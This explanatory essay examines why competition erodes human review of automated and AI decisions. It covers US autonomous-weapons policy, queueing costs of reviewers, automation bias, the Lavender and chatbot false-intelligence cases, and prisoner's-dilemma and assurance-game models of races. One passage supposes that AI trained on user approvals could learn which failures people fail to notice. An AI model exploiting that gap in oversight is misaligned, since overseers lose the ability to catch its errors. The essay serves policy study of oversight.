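# Competition and the human in the loop: why rivals drop human review of AI decisions, and whether agreements can stop it

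## What is a human in the loop, and why would competition remove one?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an automated system's decision before the system acts on it. The alternative is delegation, in which the system acts without anyone's approval. Armed forces, trading firms and AI companies all have to choose between the two, partly based on what their rivals do. Approval takes time and costs money, so a party that delegates may act sooner and more cheaply. Parties that would all rather keep people in charge might therefore drop them anyway, each because it expects the others to.

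### The decision loop

The "loop" is the cycle that any acting system repeats, whether it consists of people, machines or both. The system observes, decides, acts, and then observes the result. A share-trading program reads the current prices, decides whether to buy or sell, and sends an order to the exchange. The order shifts the price a little, and the program reads the prices again. A warship's missile defence runs the same cycle. The radar detects a fast object, the computer works out whether it is a threat, and if so, the ship launches an interceptor. The radar then shows whether the interceptor hit.

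A human is *in* the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves, as when a trader confirms each order or a sailor authorises each launch. A human is *on* the loop when the program trades or the ship fires without approval, but someone watches and can intervene. A human is *out* of the loop when nobody can intervene before the system has acted.

Warships already use more than one of these arrangements. Countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, according to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he explained that the crew of a US Navy ship can switch on an automatic mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles, because several may arrive from different directions faster than anyone could respond.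 Crews have seldom used these modes in combat, but Scharre mentions a couple of accidents in 2003 in which Patriot, a land-based air defence system, was involved in attacks on its own side.

Whether a supervisor is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on the system's speed as much as on its design. A supervisor with a stop button is on the loop only if there is time to press it. High-frequency trading programs respond within milliseconds, and Scharre points out that no person can intervene at that speed. Someone can still switch the program off, but only after the orders have gone out. A firm or an army can therefore push its supervisors out of the loop by making the machine faster, without changing any rules.

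Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, cites the US Navy's flight manual for the F/A-18 fighter, under which pilots must closely monitor a catapult launch from a carrier but "remain out of the loop". By the definitions used here, that pilot is on the loop. Pilots keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the climb angle more reliably than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that just placing a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

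The usual example given for keeping a person in the loop is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In 1983 he was watching a warning system that reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Protocol required him to report the attack to his superiors, but he reasoned that a real American strike would not consist of only five missiles and correctly judged the alarm false. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example from his own service in which human judgment failed. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and he authorised them to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

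Ramos still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians and a crouching child may be playing or planting a bomb. He would have welcomed software that flagged contradictions in what he was hearing. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing. One rescue and one mistake cannot show how often human judgment helps, but they suggest that this varies with the setting and that "keep a human in the loop" is too simple a rule for every case.

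### What US policy requires

US policy does not require a person to approve every strike, although many people believe it does. The governing document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), the think tank where Scharre is a vice president, pointed out at the time that the 2023 reissue left this wording unchanged. American diplomats had made the phrase central to their position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

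The government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon. "Human judgment" means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including a determination that the use is lawful. It does not mean manual control. A commander who has determined that the use is lawful could meet the requirement by sending an autonomous weapon into a defined area for a limited time, without approving any individual target.

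The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, and the Congressional Research Service matches its categories to the loop:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This is the human in the loop, though a guided missile that finds its own way to a chosen target also counts.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon selects and engages targets while an operator monitors it and can halt it: the human on the loop.
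- A fully *autonomous* weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention: the human out of the loop.

Pentagon policy allows the development of all these weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official whose office handled the policy's 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive does require testing and senior approval. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this extra review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack,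 provided that they fire at equipment and not at people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The warship's automatic mode falls well within the exemption for local defence, so the policy already allows for the argument from speed in one narrow area.

Even the department's own staff get this wrong. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), an unnamed defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Scharre told Rodriguez that senior officers sincerely say the same. But he added, and the directive's text confirms, that keeping humans in the loop is "not actually official US policy".

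The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* still treated the update as pending in the week of the deadline, and it remains unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. The participants in the 2026 dispute were arguing about the 2023 wording.

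One of them, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), wrote to the Secretary of Defense to warn against a rushed revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, objected in a letter to Congress that nobody has defined the key phrase and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. Horowitz, who had left government, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want weapons that work, though he too would like Congress to legislate on the human role.

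According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it would in effect require a human on the loop, who can supervise and stop the weapon but need not approve each strike. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought final passage uncertain.

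People also disagree about which machines the rule should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people read the definition as covering only the drone or missile, when the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software that merges sensor data and assigns targets. It proposes treating that software as a weapon system in its own right. If the paper is right, a military could keep a person at the controls of every drone and still have delegated the decision to strike to software.

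### The argument from competition

Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, did much to bring AI into the US military. According to Scharre, he asked how the United States would respond if its "competitors go to Terminators" and the machines' decisions turned out to be bad, but faster.

Work supposes that the rival's machines decide worse than people, and that the rival may win anyway because it acts first. The case for copying the rival would be easy if its machines decided better. Keeping human reviewers because they improve decisions does not solve the problem Work describes, since a military could be right about the quality of each decision and still lose the fight.

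Scharre thinks competition could overcome militaries' conservatism and American officers' distrust of machines that sometimes get things wrong, because "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield". Once one side gains from reacting faster, others come under pressure to speed up, even if they are uncomfortable doing so. People already cannot keep up in limited cases such as missile defence, and he expects this to spread along whole fronts over several decades. Commanders would then adjust the general guidance, like coaches on the sideline, while swarms of drones fight too fast for anyone to direct. He fears a "flash war" that escalates before either government can stop it. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently, but there is no accepted equivalent for pausing a war.

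He treats the outcome as open. Armed forces can choose how they use a technology, and in past military revolutions using it well mattered more than getting it first. He also suspects that keeping people in control of war would have some value even if machines became better at reasoning than people.

Social scientists call the general pattern a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly individually but together they produce a result that none of them wanted. For example, when one spectator at a stadium stands up to see better, those behind must stand to see at all, and soon everybody is standing with no better view than before. Sitting down alone would not help. They would all have to sit down together, and each would need some confidence that the row in front would stay seated. Whether competition over AI fits this pattern depends on what each party gains and loses by delegating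 decisions.

Officials already reason as though competition removes human reviewers. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior defence officials have said the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. NSPM-11 asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but names no country or system. A CSIS paper warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Yet the same paper concedes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone or other platform, and that Russia has only come closest. These statements are good evidence that fear of rivals shapes policy, but much weaker evidence of what the rivals are doing. A mistaken belief that the other side has dropped its reviewers could start a race as easily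 as a correct one.

Set out in full, the argument that competition will remove human reviewers, and that agreements could prevent it, consists of five claims:

1. **Human review has a cost.** It takes time, staff and communications, and sometimes the reviewer makes the decision worse.
2. **The cost weakens a competitor.** The delay or expense has to be large enough to lose battles, customers or technical leads. A cost that nobody notices creates no pressure.
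3. **Rivals can avoid the cost by delegating.** This fails wherever a machine without a reviewer makes mistakes that cost its owner more than the review would have.
4. **If every party delegates, all are worse off than if none had.** The argument needs a shared harm, meaning expected damage that falls on everyone, including those who kept their reviewers.
5. **A verified agreement could remove the disadvantage.** If each party could check that the others were keeping their reviewers too, none would lose ground by keeping its own.

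A person can accept some of these claims and reject the rest, and the following sections test each one. Most of the reasoning behind the first four comes from Work's question and Scharre's account. Scharre told Rodriguez that a speed limit on warfare sounds appealing, but that he does not know how anyone would impose one in practice.

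## What does human review cost, and which costs can a rival avoid?

Keeping a person in the loop puts a party at a disadvantage in four ways. Each decision comes later because a person needs time to make it (latency). The number of reviewers on duty limits how many decisions can be made per hour (throughput). The system needs a working connection to whoever approves its actions. Reviewers also sometimes overrule the machine when it was right. Hiring more reviewers improves throughput but not latency, though people tend to lump the two together as "speed".

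### Staff can shorten the queue but not the judgement

Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per case on average, so she can handle 30 an hour. If 25 cases arrive each hour, she seems to have time to spare. But cases do not arrive evenly. Several come at once, some take longer than two minutes, and a queue forms. In the simplest standard model, where cases arrive at random and review times vary a good deal, the mean time in hours from a case's arrival to its decision is:

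mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If reviewers can handle 30 cases an hour and 25 arrive, a case takes an average of 12 minutes, ten of waiting and two of review.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |
| More than 30 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

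When the number of cases arriving rises from 25 to 29 an hour, the reviewer has 16% more work and the delay becomes five times as long. If more than 30 arrive an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula to study teams that check AI drafts. The mean wait before review begins is the mean review time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ) and by (1 + c²)/2, where ρ is the share of capacity in use and c² measures how much review times vary. The simple formula above assumes that c² is 1. If every case took exactly two minutes, c² would be 0 and the 12 minutes would fall to 7. If a few cases needed long investigations and c² rose to 4, the 12 minutes would become 27, even with the same reviewer and the same average review time. AI can raise c² because it makes most cases quick, while its undetected mistakes come back later as long repairs. The queue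 may then get longer even though the average case gets faster.

A bigger operation might have 1,000 cases a day that need 30 minutes each. US forces struck about that many targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). Reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day, which requires 21 people on duty around the clock (500 / 24 = 20.8), or about 88 on the payroll if each works 40 hours a week. Those 21 would be busy more than 99% of the time, and on the same assumptions as before, a case would wait nearly three hours. With 25 on duty, the wait would drop to about two minutes.

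Adding reviewers increases the number of cases that can be reviewed per hour, but each case still takes 30 minutes.

This makes volume a weaker argument for delegation than it first appears. An air force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can find 25 reviewers, or several times that number if every target needs an analyst, a lawyer and a commander. The half-hour delay is harder to deal with, but it matters only when the situation changes faster than that. A mortgage lender loses nothing by waiting half an hour. A warship's crew has no time for such a review when a missile is incoming, which is why warships have their automatic mode.

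Waymo, the American robotaxi company, ran into the throughput limit in December 2025. Its cars drive themselves but can request advice from remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about 70 of these staff are on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That works as long as the cars do not all request help at once. Then, on a Saturday, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed, which made the jams worse.

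Waymo paused its service in the area, then announced a software update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The fixes did not include more staff. The decision may well have been right, since the cars had got through thousands of these junctions. But Waymo did not need pressure from a competitor to make it. The fleet had grown, and asking a person less often was an obvious way to keep it moving.

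### The connection to the reviewer

Delay in the link to the machine limits what a remote reviewer can do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If the reply takes as long as the request, a car at 30 miles an hour travels about four metres during the round trip, or nearly seven with an overseas agent, not counting the time the agent needs to think. The agents do not drive the cars, and this delay is acceptable for advice on getting around a parked lorry. But nobody has set a common limit. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven operators and found that delays vary between companies and that each decides for itself how much delay is dangerous.

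Adding reviewers does not improve the link between the reviewer and the machine, but a better radio or a shorter distance does. In war, the enemy deliberately attacks this link, as with the jamming of drones in Ukraine. A weapon that needs human approval must then either give up or act without it. A rival avoids this problem if its weapons don't need approval.

### Does the reviewer improve the decision?

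Latency, staff and links would be worth paying for if the reviewer reliably made decisions better. Often the reviewer makes them worse.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what "human in the loop" means in practice. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

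People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The second comparison is the one that matters for competition, because a rival can use the AI by itself.

The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). One team found both effects using the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

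Those experiments mostly predate modern chatbots. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The studies barely overlapped with the earlier ones but showed the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks, although the researchers warn that this is a correlation.

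Better AI has not solved the problem and may make it worse. Approving or rejecting a machine's proposal is a decision task, and newer AI systems clearly outperformed people working alone on decision tasks. As AI improves, more reviewers will be less accurate than the systems they review, as the hotel-review judges were.

This evidence is limited because the 171 results come from a small minority of the studies and vary enormously. Picking the better of two noisy scores after the fact also somewhat overstates how well the solo performer does. More importantly, an average score is a poor measure of how well review prevents rare disasters. A reviewer who spoils 20 routine decisions in 1,000 but stops one catastrophe would score badly in any of these experiments, yet might be well worth having, as Stanislav Petrov was in 1983 for a single decision.

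Evidence from real institutions is also mixed, and mostly discouraging. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews studies of American judges who receive a computer's estimate of the risk in releasing a defendant before trial. Judges often overrule recommendations to release, which increases detention, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But one evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff caught many of the tool's errors. Robotaxi companies face a similar problem, because remote staff can give their cars bad advice. All of the companies told Markey's investigators that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal safety investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car has cast doubt on that.

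### What a rival saves by delegating

A rival that delegates decisions to a machine avoids the delay of human review, the need for a link to the reviewers, and their salaries. Its decisions also improve if the machine is better than its people at that particular task. If the machine is worse, its mistakes hurt the rival, and Bartolucci and Vivo's model gives a way to compare that harm with the burden of review.

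In their model, the human time a case takes is the review time plus the chance of a missed error multiplied by the repair time. Suppose a two-minute review cuts the chance of a missed error from 5% to 1%. If a repair takes 30 minutes, review saves an average of 1.2 minutes of repair per case (4% of 30), which is less than the two minutes it takes, so the rival is right to skip it. If a repair takes two hours, review saves 4.8 minutes, and the firm that kept its reviewers has lower costs.

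That calculation includes only the errors that affect whoever made them. A customer wrongly refused a loan may give up, and a family whose house is hit by a missile by mistake will not report the error to whoever fired it. When the harm from a mistake falls on other people, the rival doesn't count it, so delegation looks worthwhile even if the machine makes bad decisions. Competition therefore pushes hardest against human review where outsiders need it most.

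### How review becomes nominal

An organisation under pressure can give reviewers less time for each case while still having a human formally approve every decision. In the example of 1,000 cases a day, cutting each review from 30 minutes to one minute reduces the daily work from 500 hours to about 17, so one person on duty can do what took 21. The latency nearly disappears as well.

Human review can weaken without anyone ordering it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who is trying to keep the whole operation moving checks less as the queue grows, because each extra minute on a case catches fewer errors than the minute before and delays every other case in the queue. It is therefore reasonable for the reviewer to approve more of the low-risk-looking cases without checking them and to spend less time on the rest.

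Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even against the evidence in front of them, and to miss problems it has not flagged. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

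The best-known military case is Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected Hamas members for bombing. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, reported that in the early days of the war personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices, despite evidence that up to 10% of them were wrong. Keating, who summarises the report, links this to the high number of civilian deaths. If the account is accurate, these strikes formally had a human in the loop, but the review gave very little protection against the system's errors.

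Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, cited four people familiar with the episode in reporting for CNN that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026. The forces were acting on an intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military looking like any other.

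Aircraft were in the air and an armed party was preparing to board the ship when officials checked the report more closely and found the error. One source called the report "entirely false" and thought it had "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

The decision to board remained with people, who were involved at every stage. Those at the later stages had time and authority, but the report's ordinary format gave them no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been officers who don't question where their data came from, and that AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. The incident is also the best argument here for keeping people involved, because people stopped the operation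 by going back to the underlying evidence. That is the slow part of review and the first to be dropped when a commander is in a hurry. The pressure to hurry is real. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story in which officials insist that the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI in case it one day has to fight China.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that reviewing makes people worse at it. They discuss AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and ask the user for permission along the way. A user who has approved a hundred harmless requests stops reading new ones, a problem known as approval fatigue. The user also no longer does the underlying work and gradually forgets how. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described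 this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine handles, the less practice its operator has for the rare emergency it cannot handle.

AI training can weaken human review in a way that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers often train AI systems on whether users approved their output. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards smooth summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next user even less careful. A system might also learn which kinds of failure people tend not to notice.

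Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The distinction is fair, but their evidence is weaker than their claim. Much of what they cite on agents consists of programmers reporting that they are bored, and the brain-activity study they mention concerned people writing essays. The loss of manual skill under automation is an old and well-supported finding, but how fast it affects people who supervise AI agents is still mostly a guess.

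### Do rules that require a human make things worse?

Green argues that human reviewers often fail and that requiring them can do harm. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they require or recommend.

The weakest rules restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Any human involvement gets around them, so they give agencies a reason to add a token reviewer, such as a clerk who signs off refusals in bulk. Other policies require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, which does not help if they tend to do so in the wrong cases. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines the word. Green finds that the usual ingredients, such as explanations of the algorithm's output, either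 fail to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve. Some guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as the sign of a real review. Green thinks this is backwards, because an agency should fix or stop using an algorithm that officials regularly need to overrule.

His main criticism is that these rules legitimise bad systems. An agency that might have had to defend a flawed algorithm can instead point to the human who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, despite usually having had no say in buying or designing the system.

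Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court required written warnings about the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is self-defeating, because if the score may not change the sentence, using it is pointless, and if it may, judges have to use their discretion to correct its errors, which the evidence suggests they do badly.

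Green proposes moving the scrutiny to an earlier stage, not leaving the decision to the algorithm alone. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, with evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval.

Approval before adoption has an advantage in a competitive setting that Green, who was writing about courts and welfare offices, had no reason to discuss. It takes time only once per system. It doesn't slow individual decisions, needs no communications link, and doesn't require 21 people on duty at night. A rival that skips it gets its system into use sooner but is no faster afterwards. But a panel that approves a system can't catch a single false alarm months later. Green's evidence also concerns risk scores and similar tools, and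 most of it predates AI agents, though nothing in the 2026 meta-analysis suggests that the newer systems are easier to oversee.

The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to write a better rule. It responds to part of Green's complaint by requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's oversight provisions suit agents poorly, because companies build agents to run largely without people. The EU has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

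### Can better design rescue the reviewer?

Mitchell and colleagues accept most of this diagnosis but still think review can work if organisations design the job around the reviewer. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, so that its answer does not anchor theirs. Managers could rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Nobody should review output they stand to benefit from. Supervisors could add known errors to the output under review to see who catches them.

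Planted errors probably offer the most benefit for the added work. Adding 20 false cases to 1,000 real ones increases the workload by 2% and measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, a figure almost no organisation now has. Supervisors have to invent errors that resemble real ones and treat the results as information about the system. If they use the results to rank employees, people will learn to spot the planted cases. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

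*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's workload to the number of cases one person can properly handle. When the load exceeds that limit, the organisation must slow the system down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a similar cap and calculates the expected wait as the backlog divided by the number of cases cleared per hour. If arrivals stay above the cap, the wait keeps growing. The cap protects the quality of review but slows decisions, which immediately puts a company or an army at a disadvantage if its rival has no cap.

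Sending only the risky cases to a person is more attractive to a competitor than reviewing every case. If software could safely handle 95% of the 1,000 daily cases, the remaining 50 would take 25 hours of review, or roughly one person on duty at any time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests automating actions that are low-risk and reversible, and keeping people for those that are irreversible, novel or uncertain. This fits the finding that people and AI do better when they divide the work. But it depends on sorting the cases correctly, and a system that is confidently wrong, like the chatbot that misread the ship's cargo, will not mark its answer as uncertain. Sorting by consequence is safer than sorting by the system's confidence, because boarding a Chinese ship is a grave step however sure anyone is about the cargo.

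Most of the other remedies bring back some of the work that made delegation tempting. A reviewer who has to reach her own verdict before seeing the machine's must go through the case from the beginning, which takes the full 30 minutes.

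## What kind of race is this, and when does it trap the rivals?

A party might drop its human reviewers because it hopes to get ahead of a rival, or only because it fears falling behind. The difference matters for agreements because proof that the rival still has its reviewers would reassure a party that fears falling behind, but a party that wants to get ahead would see it as an opportunity. A small two-player game shows when each motive dominates, and economists and political scientists have built larger models of the same problem.

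### Two rivals and four outcomes

Each of two rivals can either keep human review or delegate. The numbers here illustrate the logic and do not estimate anything.

A party that keeps review loses s, which is all the friction of review minus what the party saves when reviewers catch mistakes. A party that delegates alone gains g and its rival loses g, as when a faster army takes ground from a slower one. If both delegate, neither is faster than the other, so the gains cancel out. Each party that delegates also imposes a harm r on both, such as the expected damage from a war that starts by accident.

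| What the two parties do | Payoff to the first party | With s = 1, g = 3, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | −s | −1 |
| Only the first delegates | g − r | 1 |
| Only the first keeps review | −s − g − r | −6 |
| Both delegate | −2r | −4 |

If the rival keeps its reviewers, the first party gets −1 by keeping its own and 1 by delegating. If the rival delegates, the first party gets −6 by keeping its reviewers and −4 by delegating. Delegating is two points better either way. The same is true for the rival, so both delegate and get −4 when they could have had −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not help, because a party that fully believes its rival's promise still does better by delegating.

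In general, a party that delegates saves s, improves its position by g and adds r to its own expected harm. Delegating therefore pays whenever r is less than s + g, whatever the rival does. Both parties are worse off delegating than keeping review when 2r is more than s. That leaves three cases:

- **r is more than s + g** (above 4 here). Restraint pays by itself. A party keeps its reviewers even if the rival does not, because its own machines would hurt it more than the lost ground does.
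- **r is between s/2 and s + g** (from 0.5 to 4). This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- **r is less than s/2** (below 0.5). Both gain from delegating, and an agreement to keep the reviewers would make both worse off.

People who favour agreements tend to overlook the case where r is small. This may be true of much routine office work, where reviewers are expensive and mistakes do little harm. But r includes only the harm to the two rivals. If their machines mostly hurt outsiders, the rivals have no reason to negotiate, and the victims would need a law to protect them.

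Rivals can also disagree about r. A government that estimates r at 0.3 will sincerely think an agreement is a bad deal, while a neighbour that estimates it at 2 will see a trap that both should want to escape.

The size of g affects only how tempting it is to delegate, not whether an agreement is worth having, because one party's gain is the other's loss. If g were zero and the other numbers stayed the same, both parties would keep their reviewers without any agreement. Making speed less decisive can therefore remove the trap even if AI gets no safer.

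Making AI safer can leave both rivals worse off. Suppose r starts at 5, so neither rival delegates and each gets −1. If engineers then reduce r to 3, each rival has an incentive to delegate, so both do, and each gets −6. They don't get back to −1 until r falls to 0.5.

This toy game exaggerates the effect, because the parties can only delegate everything or nothing. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a similar result in a richer model, where two states learn about a dangerous technology over time and choose when to deploy it. If the states have been avoiding the riskiest versions, research that makes those versions safer does less good than expected, or even increases the danger, because the states start using them. The paper calls this risk compensation. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore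 a related model, and *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

### When fear is enough

So far, moving first has gained a party exactly as much as falling behind has cost its rival. The two need not match. An army with no wish to attack anyone gains little by being faster than its neighbour, but it could lose a war by being slower. Suppose the gain from moving first is only 0.5, while the loss from falling behind is still 3. The first party's payoffs are then:

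| | Rival keeps review | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First party keeps review | −1 | −6 |
| First party delegates | −1.5 | −4 |

Now each party does best by matching its rival. Keeping reviewers is better if the rival keeps them (−1 against −1.5), and delegating is better if the rival delegates (−4 against −6). This is an assurance game. The parties can end up in a race that neither wanted, because once both have delegated, neither wants to go back alone.

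A party does better on average by keeping its reviewers only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival is keeping its own. If p is the probability that the rival is keeping them, keeping review is worth −p − 6(1 − p) on average and delegating is worth −1.5p − 4(1 − p), and the two are equal when p is 0.8. A party that is 75% sure will therefore delegate, even though it would prefer that both keep review and its rival probably has kept it. If the loss from falling behind were 1.5 instead of 3, the threshold would drop to 50%.

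The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this kind of fear in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. They respond in kind, and all of them may end up more exposed, although none intended to attack. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attackers have the advantage over defenders and states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

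Both of Jervis's conditions matter for human review. If a slower army can still defend itself, falling behind does it less harm, which is why the required confidence dropped from 80% to 50%. Telling defence from attack is harder, because the software that lets an army survive a surprise attack may also help it launch one, and the rival cannot easily see whether a person still approves each strike.

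*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two examples of races that began with an overestimate of the enemy. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get there first. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviets had four missiles to their own 40.

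If fear of falling behind had been the only motive, that discovery should have ended the build-up. But the United States kept building, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The missile race may have begun as an assurance game, but by then it had other causes. Credible information can remove a government's fear of falling behind, but the government may keep racing because it wants to stay ahead.

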